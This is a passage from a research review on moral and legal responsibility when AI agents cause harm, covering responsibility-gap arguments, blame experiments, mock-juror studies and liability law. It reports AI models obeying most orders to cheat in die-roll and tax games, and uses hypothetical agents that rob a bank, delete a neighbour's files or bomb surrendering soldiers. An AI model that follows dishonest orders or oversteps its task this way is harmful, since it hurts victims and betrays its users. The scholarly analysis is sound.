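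### What experiments could add

A poll can show that 87% of Britons object to a kind of tool, but it takes an experiment to show which facts about the case led them to object. In the Grok case, researchers could tell half the participants that the images came from Musk's company, xAI, and the other half that they came from an unfamiliar company. If participants blamed the unfamiliar company much less, some of the anger at xAI would come from dislike of Musk, as Alicke's idea of blame validation predicts.

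The same method would distinguish giving Anthropic credit from agreeing with it. Researchers could tell some participants that the company kept its contract after refusing and others that it lost the contract, then ask everyone to rate how much praise it deserved. For a case like Minab, they could vary whether the officer had ten seconds or an hour to check the target. If people blamed the officer as much when he had ten seconds as when he had an hour, that would be direct evidence of a moral crumple zone.

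Pollsters could include these comparisons in a national survey, with separate ratings for the user, the machine, the operator and the vendor. That would combine the control of an experiment with a representative sample and a case people already care about. Experiments with invented characters may underestimate how much people's loyalties affect whom they blame, because a character like Henry Brown has no political party and his bank robbery was never in the news.

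## The responsibility-gap argument against what the public believes

If Henry asks only for quick money and a properly tested AI robs the bank anyway, most people would probably blame the AI and some would blame Henry. Several philosophers think it would be unjust to blame anyone. They argue that a machine can cause serious harm for which nobody is morally responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap. It differs from an accountability gap, which can open when someone is guilty but gets away with it.

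### Why nobody might be responsible

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. This is easy to apply to ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

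Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator that learns from the traffic in its building how to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it went into service. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay is not a defect either. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with harm it cannot justly blame on anyone.

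In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to a war crime. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. As Kneer and Christen (2024) summarise his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks the aircraft cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires being open to punishment and a machine cannot suffer.

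Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. No human controlled or could have foreseen what the machine did.
2. People deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow goes further and argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so nobody should develop or use weapons that make such responsibility impossible.

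Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three premises. Few people would give up the link between blame and control, since it explains why we excuse a careful driver whose wheel comes off without warning. Altehenger and colleagues dispute the claim about machines, but the blame they defend is only a negative judgment, which doesn't entitle anyone to damages. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the humans lacked control.

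### What an order changes

Nobody ordered the harm in either example. When Henry tells an AI to infiltrate a bank, he knows roughly what will happen and could prevent it by not asking. He doesn't need to know how the AI will get in, just as someone who hires a burglar doesn't need to know how to pick a lock. By Matthias's own standard, the operator is responsible when a machine behaves as described in its instructions. An explicit harmful order therefore leaves no responsibility gap for the harm that was ordered.

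An order may leave a responsibility gap for harm it does not name. If the AI gets into the bank by crashing a network that a hospital also uses, and a patient dies, Henry can say that he never foresaw a death, because he ordered a theft and the AI chose the method. The strength of that excuse depends on how surprising the method was. Most people are unlikely to be generous to someone who was committing a crime. Adam, who ordered only a beating, still received heavy blame when the man he hired killed the victim.

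The premise about control is closer to true when the order is vague. For example, Henry asks for money, the AI decides to steal it, and he finds out afterwards. But his ignorance excuses him only if he didn't expect the AI to do anything illegal. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

A responsibility gap exists only if the vendor is blameless too. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator company might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. This concession is important because a company has complete control over whether to sell a product, even though it may have no control over what the product does at a given moment. A vendor that ignored a warning about its AI therefore cannot use the responsibility gap as a defence.

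A true responsibility gap requires an order-giver who meant no harm, a vendor that took reasonable care and an operator who had no reason to step in. Such cases could be common, because a careful vendor may know that its agent will occasionally do something terrible but not know when. A vendor can be at fault for accepting too high a risk, so Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this statistical knowledge as no help in assigning responsibility. If the risk was reasonable, though, the harm looks like an ordinary accident, and Matthias accepts that society already holds no one responsible for some accidents and shares their cost through insurance and taxes.

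### The retribution gap

People may find it harder to accept an accident when a machine appears to have decided to cause it. John Danaher, who later wrote about the achievement gap, based a separate argument on this in 2016. He claims that people are retributivists, meaning that when an agent causes harm, they want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If this desire has no fitting target, the result is a retribution gap.

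Danaher expects these gaps to have bad consequences. People may look for a scapegoat and punish a programmer who took every precaution. Companies may exploit the same impulse by steering blame towards their robots. If the legal system keeps refusing to punish anyone, people may lose trust in it. Danaher also thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment for its own sake, and he worries that frequent gaps would help those who want to abandon that idea.

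In a 2023 draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen point out that the evidence for the psychological claim is mixed, and that many psychologists think punishment serves social purposes instead. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) offer a possible real example in *Hiding Behind Machines*. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. They may have been looking for something to punish, but they may also have been afraid of the cars.

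People want more than punishment after a machine causes harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*. Kneer and Christen summarise the definitions, and the examples here apply them to the bank.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who justly deserves blame or legal liability | Henry meant no harm and the vendor was careful |
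| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what the system did | The vendor's engineers cannot work out why the AI chose theft |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from a public agency | A regulator's AI freezes the wrong accounts and officials cannot say why |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties towards the system's behaviour and are able and willing to carry them out | No one at the vendor thinks it is their job to check whether the AI can reach banks |

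An explicit order closes the culpability gap, at least for the person who gave it, but it can leave the other gaps open. Even if Henry confesses, the vendor may be unable to explain why the AI obeyed him after refusing the same request the day before. Secrecy can also produce what looks like an accountability gap. The public lacks an official explanation of the Minab strike mainly because the Pentagon has not released one, which is a different problem from software that nobody understands.

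### Who might answer for the machine after all

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist or that they matter. Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a practice flexible enough to cover new technology. This explains why people will keep assigning responsibility, but not why they would be right to. Peter Königs asks believers in the gap to say exactly when one occurs and why anyone should worry about it. For harmful orders, his challenge is more damaging than Tigard's argument, because so many supposed gaps disappear once someone asks what the order-giver expected and what the vendor knew.

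Sven Nyholm offers a more practical reply, which de Jong (2019) explains in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. Nyholm sees a self-driving car as a junior partner in a collaboration with humans who set its goals and can stop or update it. To find the most responsible human, he would ask who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works.

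De Jong objects that the answers may point to different people. A driver tells the car to go to the grocery store, and the manufacturer's software picks the route. If the car crashes on the way, the driver chose the goal and the manufacturer chose the means, but the two were never really working together. Henry and the vendor are in the same position when he asks for money and its product decides how to get it. Investigators may identify everyone involved and still find that their small shares of blame do not add up to the harm. This difficulty is real, but it does not prove that there is a responsibility gap. Even without machines, some harms are much larger than the faults behind them, as when a moment's inattention causes a fatal crash.

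A blunter solution is to make one person answer for whatever the machine does. Military law already does something similar through command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes that he or she should have stopped subordinates from committing. According to de Jong, Danaher raises three objections to extending the idea to robots:

- A strict rule would sometimes punish people who could not have anticipated the harm, and the public may find that unjust. Relaxing the rule would bring back the problem, because the blame would again fall short of the harm.
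- Fear of punishment might discourage companies from developing useful robots.
- Many robots come from loose networks of companies with no clear hierarchy, so it may be hard to say in advance who is in command.

The first objection is weak when someone ordered the crime, because nobody needs a special rule to punish Henry for a robbery he asked for. It is stronger when his request was innocent. The worry about discouraging companies is about the rule's effects rather than its fairness, and some discouragement may be good if the product commits robberies. The third objection is probably the most serious for AI agents, since one company may train the model, another may turn it into a product, and a third may supply the tool that moves the money. But it applies mainly to the companies, because it is usually clear who typed the instruction.

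### A general, a pilot and a war crime

Philosophers can argue that nobody is responsible for the bombing in Sparrow's example, but the public might disagree. Kneer and Christen tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI that can make its own decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how much causal and moral responsibility the pilot and the general each had for the deaths.

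Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whoever did it. They held EMEX2 much less morally responsible than Woods, but held Smith more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods. The table shows the size of each difference as d, the measure from the drone studies, on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Moral responsibility | All | United States | Japan | Germany |
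|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much lower for the AI pilot than the human pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much higher for the general when the pilot was an AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Difference in the average for pilot and general together | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Despite these differences, participants did not find it absurd to hold a machine responsible. EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Smith's was clearly above the midpoint in all three countries when he sent EMEX2, but only in Japan when he sent Woods.

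The last row of the table matters most for the gap argument. Replacing the human pilot with a machine did not significantly reduce the average responsibility assigned to the pair in any of the countries. The study was almost certain to detect a medium difference, so responsibility very probably did not fall sharply. It could have missed a small drop, especially in Germany, where 117 participants were too few to tell whether a difference of 0.33 was real.

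Participants rated neither Smith nor EMEX2 near the bottom of the scale, as they would have if they agreed with Sparrow. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher, because people still want to hold somebody responsible where, on Sparrow's argument, nobody is. But the participants saw two culprits, just as they did when Woods was flying. People therefore don't notice a retribution gap in a case like this. It would appear later, if a court acquitted Smith for lack of control and could not try EMEX2.

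How worrying this is depends on who is right about Smith. If he could not have foreseen the bombing, people are willing to condemn an innocent man, and they condemn him more because he used a machine. If sending an AI that makes its own decisions into battle is itself reckless, people are right to hold him more responsible. In either case, people assign some of the responsibility to EMEX2, and punishing Smith would not satisfy anyone who wants the machine punished. But Kneer and Christen did not ask about punishment, and Lee and colleagues found that people's willingness to punish a robot does not always match their willingness to blame it. The ratings therefore support only part of Danaher's claim.

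Kneer and Christen also conclude that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines. Their results suggest the opposite, since people held Smith more responsible when he sent EMEX2. Kneer and Christen point out that people still held him less responsible than Woods, the human pilot. But Woods dropped the bomb himself, so this comparison does not show whether using a machine reduces a commander's responsibility.

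The story is also a limited guide to harmful orders. Smith ordered an attack on a factory and the pilot chose the crime, which makes the case closer to Henry's request for money than to his order to hack. Participants could not rate the company that built EMEX2. If Smith had ordered the pilot to kill the prisoners, there would have been no responsibility gap, and his rating would probably have been close to the maximum with either pilot.

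### Asking a machine to cheat without saying so

If vague instructions weaken the case against an order-giver, people who want to do wrong have a reason to be vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether they take advantage of this. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

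About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. The figure fell to about 75% when they wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number, and to about 50% when they chose example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same.

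The dial may exaggerate the dishonesty, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the scoring alone does not explain the result.

This matters for the claim that nobody controls what a learning machine does. A participant who turned the dial to profit did not choose any particular lie. But the rolls were fixed, so the only way to make more money was to misreport them. In a separate check on the training examples, most people correctly predicted how the machine would behave. The participants who chose profit still controlled whether cheating took place, which is what matters for blame, even though they had given up control over the details.

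Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for it no more often from the machine than from the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. So the chance to be vague seems to encourage dishonest requests much more than the use of a machine does.

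Across the two games, the human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The four AI models, which were from 2023 and 2024, obeyed about 95% of such orders in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Later models may behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but it is hard to add such a ban for every kind of wrongdoing.

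A dishonest order-giver gains something by using a machine instead of a person, even if nobody blames him any less. A human subordinate may refuse, and if he obeys, a court can punish him too. The machines in these games were much less likely than the humans to refuse, and no court could have punished them.

### Whether other people let the delegator off

Köbis and colleagues measured cheating, so their results cannot show whether people who hand a job to a machine are criticized less. Feier and colleagues studied this in a German laboratory, where 149 people solved logic puzzles and then decided whether to use their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors as often as the participants did. A randomly chosen answer then determined whether a third person received extra money. That person could raise or cut the decision-maker's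 pay by up to four euros.

| Average reward, in units of 10 euro cents | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate, good outcome | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Human delegate, bad outcome | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine delegate, good outcome | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Machine delegate, bad outcome | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

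The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The study did not test whether the benefit of using a machine was significantly larger than the benefit of using a human, and the two differ by only about 35 cents. Participants also gave almost as much extra to people who used the machine successfully as to those who used it unsuccessfully, so they may have thought the machine was a sensible choice. Even after a bad outcome, the average response was still a reward, and the worst anyone in the experiment had done was pick a delegate who got a puzzle wrong.

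*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) also found little reaction to delegation itself. Participants were about as generous towards partners who had chosen to let a language model decide for them as towards partners whose decision had been given to the model at random. People seem fairly relaxed about someone delegating a harmless decision to a machine, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who delegated a crime. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants still blamed Henry heavily for a crime he delegated to an AI once he had named the bank.

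Decision-makers in the German experiment did not try to exploit the machine either. They delegated to it slightly more often than others delegated to a human (56% against 46%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of those who delegated thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Making excuses for oneself

People who give orders to an AI can also blame themselves less than they would blame someone else. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,259 participants imagined themselves or someone else doing wrong with the help of an AI. In one study, the driver of a self-driving Tesla picks its "Assertive" mode and the car hits a pedestrian. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than they judged another driver. They also thought the car was more capable of perceiving and deciding when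 they imagined it was theirs.

In another study, 587 participants rated a person's choice to keep $8 when sharing $10 with a stranger, after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. The scale ran from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good). When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants gave themselves −11.6 and another person −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, they gave themselves −18.2 and the other person −12.9.

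The AI's approval made participants judge themselves more leniently, as Dong and Bocian predicted, but it made them judge the other person more harshly. Someone who says that his AI told him it was fine may therefore believe his own excuse while other people think worse of him for it. The study does not explain why they would, but perhaps asking a machine for moral permission looks like searching for an excuse.

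A third study suggests that people show the same leniency to members of their own group, here those of the same gender. Its printed significance tests appear to be reversed, so it adds little evidence. All three studies used imaginary situations, and Delphi gave advice rather than following orders.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants acting as commanders repeatedly decided whether to have a real, mildly painful electric shock sent to another participant, and earned five cents for each one. Either a human or a simple robot pressed the button on the commander's instruction, and both always obeyed. In a third condition, the participant only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human.

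| | Shocks ordered, out of 60 | Felt responsibility, % |
|---|---|---|
| First study, commanding a human | 24.3 | 81 |
| First study, commanding a robot | 24.1 | 82 |
| First study, passing on orders | 24.6 | 56 |
| Second study, commanding a human | 22.5 | 76 |
| Second study, commanding a robot | 22.6 | 86 |
| Second study, passing on orders | 27.5 | 56 |

Commanders ordered as many shocks through the robot as through the human. In the second study, with 48 participants, they felt more responsible when they used the robot, and their brains reacted more strongly to the victim's pain. The first study, with 40, found no clear difference in either. Commanders can apparently share some responsibility with a human who presses the button, but not with a machine. Participants felt much less responsible when they only passed on someone else's order. An employee who relays a manager's harmful order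 to an AI may therefore feel less guilty than a manager who types it in.

The commanders could choose only between "shock" and "no shock", so they could not give vague orders. This may be why the robot did not tempt them to do more harm, whereas the dial in the die game tempted most people to cheat. Someone who gives a more capable machine a goal and lets it work out the rest has an excuse that the commanders did not have with the button-pressing robot.

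Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding ways of instructing a machine that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what it would do. One option is for an agent to state its plan before it acts. If Henry asked for quick money and the AI replied that it intended to break into Zonda National Bank, he would have to approve the robbery or stop it, and he could no longer say he hadn't foreseen it. But the plan would have to be short and clear enough for him to understand, and he would need time to read it. Otherwise his approval would only make him a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame in the vendor's place.

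## Where blame goes when the law cannot hold the machine liable

Jurors who blame an AI agent for robbing a bank cannot make it pay. If they assign it a fifth of the fault, someone else must pay that share or the bank won't recover that part of its money. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI from the list of parties, many mock jurors who had blamed it moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it, which the researchers call "blame leakage".

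### Four accidents, judged three times

The 199 participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four civil cases in which somebody lost $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and some older software, then shares recordings in which she cries that kidnappers have taken her. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays.
- A man follows an AI diet plan and a friend's suggestion to fast. The plan warns people with kidney conditions to see a doctor first. He has one, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
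- An author emails his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The system learns the text and later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, so the publisher cancels the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It frees space on the server by deleting files, most of which belong to his neighbour's electronics shop.

In every case, the victim sues the user and the deployer, which here is the company that built and supplied the AI. Jurors first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then divided the points again, knowing that the AI could not be given any. Finally, they learned how a court would turn their percentages into payments and divided the points a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed the payments.

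The roughly 36% of jurors who blamed the AI did so mostly in two cases. Jurors assigned it some fault in 40% of judgments about the novel's manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted files, but in only 16% of those about the fake kidnapping and 10% of those about the diet. These differences fit the facts, since the AI itself leaked the manuscript and deleted the files, whereas nobody could show that the scammer had used its recording, and a doctor testified that the diet was safe.

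### One manuscript and three verdicts

Three jurors at first divided blame for the manuscript identically: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They disagreed once they could no longer assign blame to the AI.

One juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another thought that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and raised all three of their shares in proportion. Those shares had totaled 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The third juror raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

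The table shows how much compensation the author would receive under each verdict if two rules apply. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share.

| What happens to the AI's 15% | Author's fault | Deployer's fault | Editor's fault | Author recovers if both defendants pay | Author recovers if the editor has no money |
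|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbs it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| It leaks to the author and the editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Compared with full absorption, the leak costs the author $15,000 if the editor can pay and $25,000 if he cannot. The deployer gains the most, because it owes $30,000 instead of $55,000. Its share of the fault is even lower than the 40% it had when the juror could still blame its product. If the editor can pay, the author receives $75,000, the same amount as if the court had left 15% of the fault with the AI and nobody had paid for it.

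Some American courts apply contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even partly at fault gets nothing. Under that rule, all three verdicts would leave the author with no compensation, because even the most generous juror thought he was 10% at fault.

### How often blame leaks

Nguyen and colleagues examined 97 judgments in which a juror had given the AI some fault. They compared each one with what would have happened if the deployer had taken on the AI's whole share of the fault. In 71 of them (73%), at least part of that share went to someone other than the deployer. It went only to the user in 31 cases, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

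By this standard, even the juror who raised every share in proportion let blame leak, although that juror's view of the humans and the company relative to one another had not changed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used a stricter benchmark, proportional growth. By that benchmark, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), going to the user in 13, the victim in 10, and both in 3. They left out two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, because no one else had a share to scale up.

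The 27% better reflects jurors' opinions, because it includes only those who became harsher on the user or victim relative to the deployer. For anyone who thinks that a company should answer for everything its product does, the 73% is the better measure of the financial effect, since even a proportional increase in fault costs the victim money. Neither figure describes jurors in general, because three-quarters of all judgments had already given the AI no fault.

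The survey reminded jurors of their earlier answers, so misremembering does not explain why they changed them. But no group judged the cases twice with the AI still on the list, and some people may have changed their minds just because they had a second chance to think. No group saw only the three legal parties from the start, as real jurors would. Asking about the AI first may have prompted people to assign it fault they would otherwise have given to the deployer, in which case the experiment partly created the share that later leaked.

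### If somebody had ordered the crime

None of the users in these accidents ordered a crime. The restaurant owner is most like Henry in the version of the bank story where Henry asks only for quick money. Both men give an innocent instruction, and the AI picks a harmful way to carry it out. Moving the AI's fault to such a user is hard to justify unless he ignored an obvious risk.

If Henry orders the robbery, jurors have a much better reason to move some of the AI's share to him. In Carro and Lagnado's study in which the vendor ignored a warning, the blame ratings work out to 41% for Henry, 36% for the vendor and 23% for the AI. If the vendor took on the AI's whole share, it would have 59%. If the AI's share were divided in proportion to the other two, Henry would have 53% and the vendor 47%. These are ratings of moral blame, not findings of legal fault. But if a court divided fault the same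 way, a bank that could collect nothing from Henry would get $59,000 from the vendor for every $100,000 stolen in the first case and $47,000 in the second.

So shifting blame to a criminal user may be fair and still leave the victim worse off. Jurors may also be less likely to blame the victim when the user is a criminal. In the manuscript and deleted-files cases, the victims had ignored advice that would have protected them, and jurors had no wrongdoer to compare them with. A bank with weak security might seem less blameworthy when compared with a man who set out to rob it. Researchers could test this by having the restaurant owner order the AI to delete his neighbour's files.

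A criminal order also brings in criminal law, where the main question is punishment rather than money. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that both a criminal act and criminal intent can plausibly exist in certain advanced AI agents. The obstacle is culpability, because on many theories of punishment a penalty must not exceed what the offender deserves, and criminal responsibility presupposes the capacities of a moral agent. A court that accepted this could find that the agent intended the robbery but have no basis for punishing it. The court could still punish Henry, because his guilt does not depend on what the agent deserves.

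### Adding the machine's share to its employer's

American courts can already move one party's fault to another through vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs that an employee commits at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania law can make one defendant pay the other defendants' shares.

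If a court treated the AI as the deployer's employee, it would add the AI's 15% in the manuscript case to the deployer's 40%. Jurors would first have to assign the AI a share. Because the court would then add that share to the deployer's, jurors could not shift any of it elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that companies would then gain no legal advantage by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

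It is less clear who the employer is. The AI was doing the editor's reading, so a court might decide it worked for him. His share would then rise to 50%, and an author who could collect nothing from him would get only $40,000 from the deployer. When Henry uses an agent on his accounting firm's licence, the firm looks more like the agent's employer than the vendor does. Vicarious liability therefore protects the victim only if the court picks an employer that can pay.

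### Making one defendant pay for everyone

Joint and several liability does not change the jury's percentages. It lets the victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, who then bears the risk that the others cannot pay. Under the leaky verdict of 25%, 30% and 45%, the author could collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the editor had no money. If the court also added the AI's share to the deployer's, the author could collect $90,000.

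Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for cases in which people or companies deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon, which normally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, already make exceptions for some spills of hazardous substances. But the rule cannot help when blame leaks to the victim, because the court subtracts the victim's share before anyone pays. In 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, blame leaked only to the victim. The proposal also covers only unintentional conduct, so it would not apply to a bank robbery ordered by Henry.

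The final stage of the experiment tested whether jurors who know the rule will invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. It covered joint and several liability, contributory negligence and a milder version of each. Jurors rarely moved a share of fault across the point at which payments changed sharply. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments after learning one of these rules, compared with 3 of 131 after learning only rules without such a point.

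Some of the exceptions look suspicious. After learning that a deployer with at least 51% of the fault could have to pay for everyone, one juror raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, reasoning that the company might have given the editor cause to think the manuscript was safe. The case description mentioned no such assurance. Another juror lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

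Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to abuse the rule they propose. The small number of crossings supports this conclusion, and none of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. When they combined the rules, though, verdicts for the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common, a small but statistically significant increase. The participants also faced no real victim and no lawyer urging them to find the company at fault.

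### Strict liability for a defective product

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. One of the main reasons for it, which the American judge Roger Traynor gave in a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, is that the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI products.

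The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The victim has to prove the defect and its causal link to the damage. But a court must presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

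These rules would stop a manufacturer from reducing its liability by blaming a malicious user. Suppose Henry orders an agent to shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient dies. If the agent was defective because it obeyed, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the family by pointing to Henry's crime. It also cannot limit its liability to the family by contract, so a term like xAI's, which makes users responsible for what the system produces, would not help. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A court can also reduce the award for the victim's own fault.

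The directive is much less useful for the bank. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Stolen deposits do not fit easily into any of these categories. In the mock jurors' cases, the cancelled book deal and the shop's deleted business records are not covered, and the payment to the scammer probably isn't either. The dieter's kidney injury is covered, but his own doctor said the AI's plan had not caused it. Victims in Europe will still depend on national law for most purely financial losses.

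### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the state approved in May 2026, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies from 1 January 2027 to discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, in which automated technology played a material part. The deployer in this law is the operator, the business that uses the technology to make decisions, whereas the deployer in the mock-jury cases was the vendor.

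The law assigns no share of fault to the machine, and a business cannot defend itself by saying that it used one. The law also adds no new way to put fault on the person who complains, so a rejected applicant is better protected from leakage than the author was. If the applicant has no fault and a jury would have divided the rest 40 to 35 between the developer and the deployer, their shares become 53% and 47%. But the law creates no new joint and several liability, so unless another law allows it, the applicant bears the risk that one of them cannot pay.

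A harmful order could leave the operator solely liable. Under this law, the developer is liable only if the business used the technology in a way the developer had intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. If a landlord told a screening tool to reject applicants of a particular religion, and the developer had never offered it for that purpose, the landlord alone would probably be liable, even if the developer could easily have made the tool refuse.

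The author of the leaked novel would fare very differently under the four approaches. In the table's scenario, the editor cannot pay, and the jury returns the leaky verdict unless the court itself moves the AI's share.

| Rule | What it moves | Who takes it on | What the author collects from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability alone | Nothing | Nobody | $30,000 |
| Vicarious liability | The AI's 15% of the fault | The deployer, if the court treats it as the employer | $55,000 |
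| Joint and several liability | The duty to pay the editor's 45% | The deployer | $75,000 |
| EU product liability | The duty to pay for everything but the victim's own fault | The manufacturer | Nothing, because the loss is not covered |
| Colorado's law | Nothing; it divides fault between the companies | The developer and the business using its tool | Nothing, because this is not a discrimination case |

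### Punishing a machine that cannot pay

A victim who is fully compensated may still want somebody punished. In 2017, a European Parliament report proposed a legal status for robots that would make them liable for damage they caused. Opponents objected that a machine has no assets and cannot suffer, and that the people behind it could use it to avoid responsibility. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans what they thought.

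Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human committing a harmful act in medicine or war. They rated how responsible the agent was, how aware it was of its actions and how much it deserved punishment, on a four-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 3. Those who read about a machine also said whether punishing it would work and whether they would let machines own assets.

| Average rating | Machine | Human |
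|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines moderately, though less than the humans. Yet they doubted that punishment would give a machine what it deserved (−0.89, where negative numbers mean disagreement) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. They did think machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results.

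Lima and colleagues see a contradiction between wanting to punish machines and thinking that punishment would fail. Some of this contradiction may come from averaging the answers of people with different views. Participants who thought punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved tended to want more punishment, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28, and a significant number of participants wanted none at all. But these correlations are modest, so many people probably did want to punish a machine without expecting the punishment to achieve much.

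A desire to reform the machine does not explain well why people wanted to punish it. Retraining a dangerous agent is sensible, and some people may have meant this by "punishment". If so, people who believed more strongly that machines can learn should have wanted to punish them more, but the two were uncorrelated (−0.02). Perhaps people wanted to condemn the act publicly. Lee and colleagues suggest that victims might make robots scapegoats when they can find no human to hold accountable.

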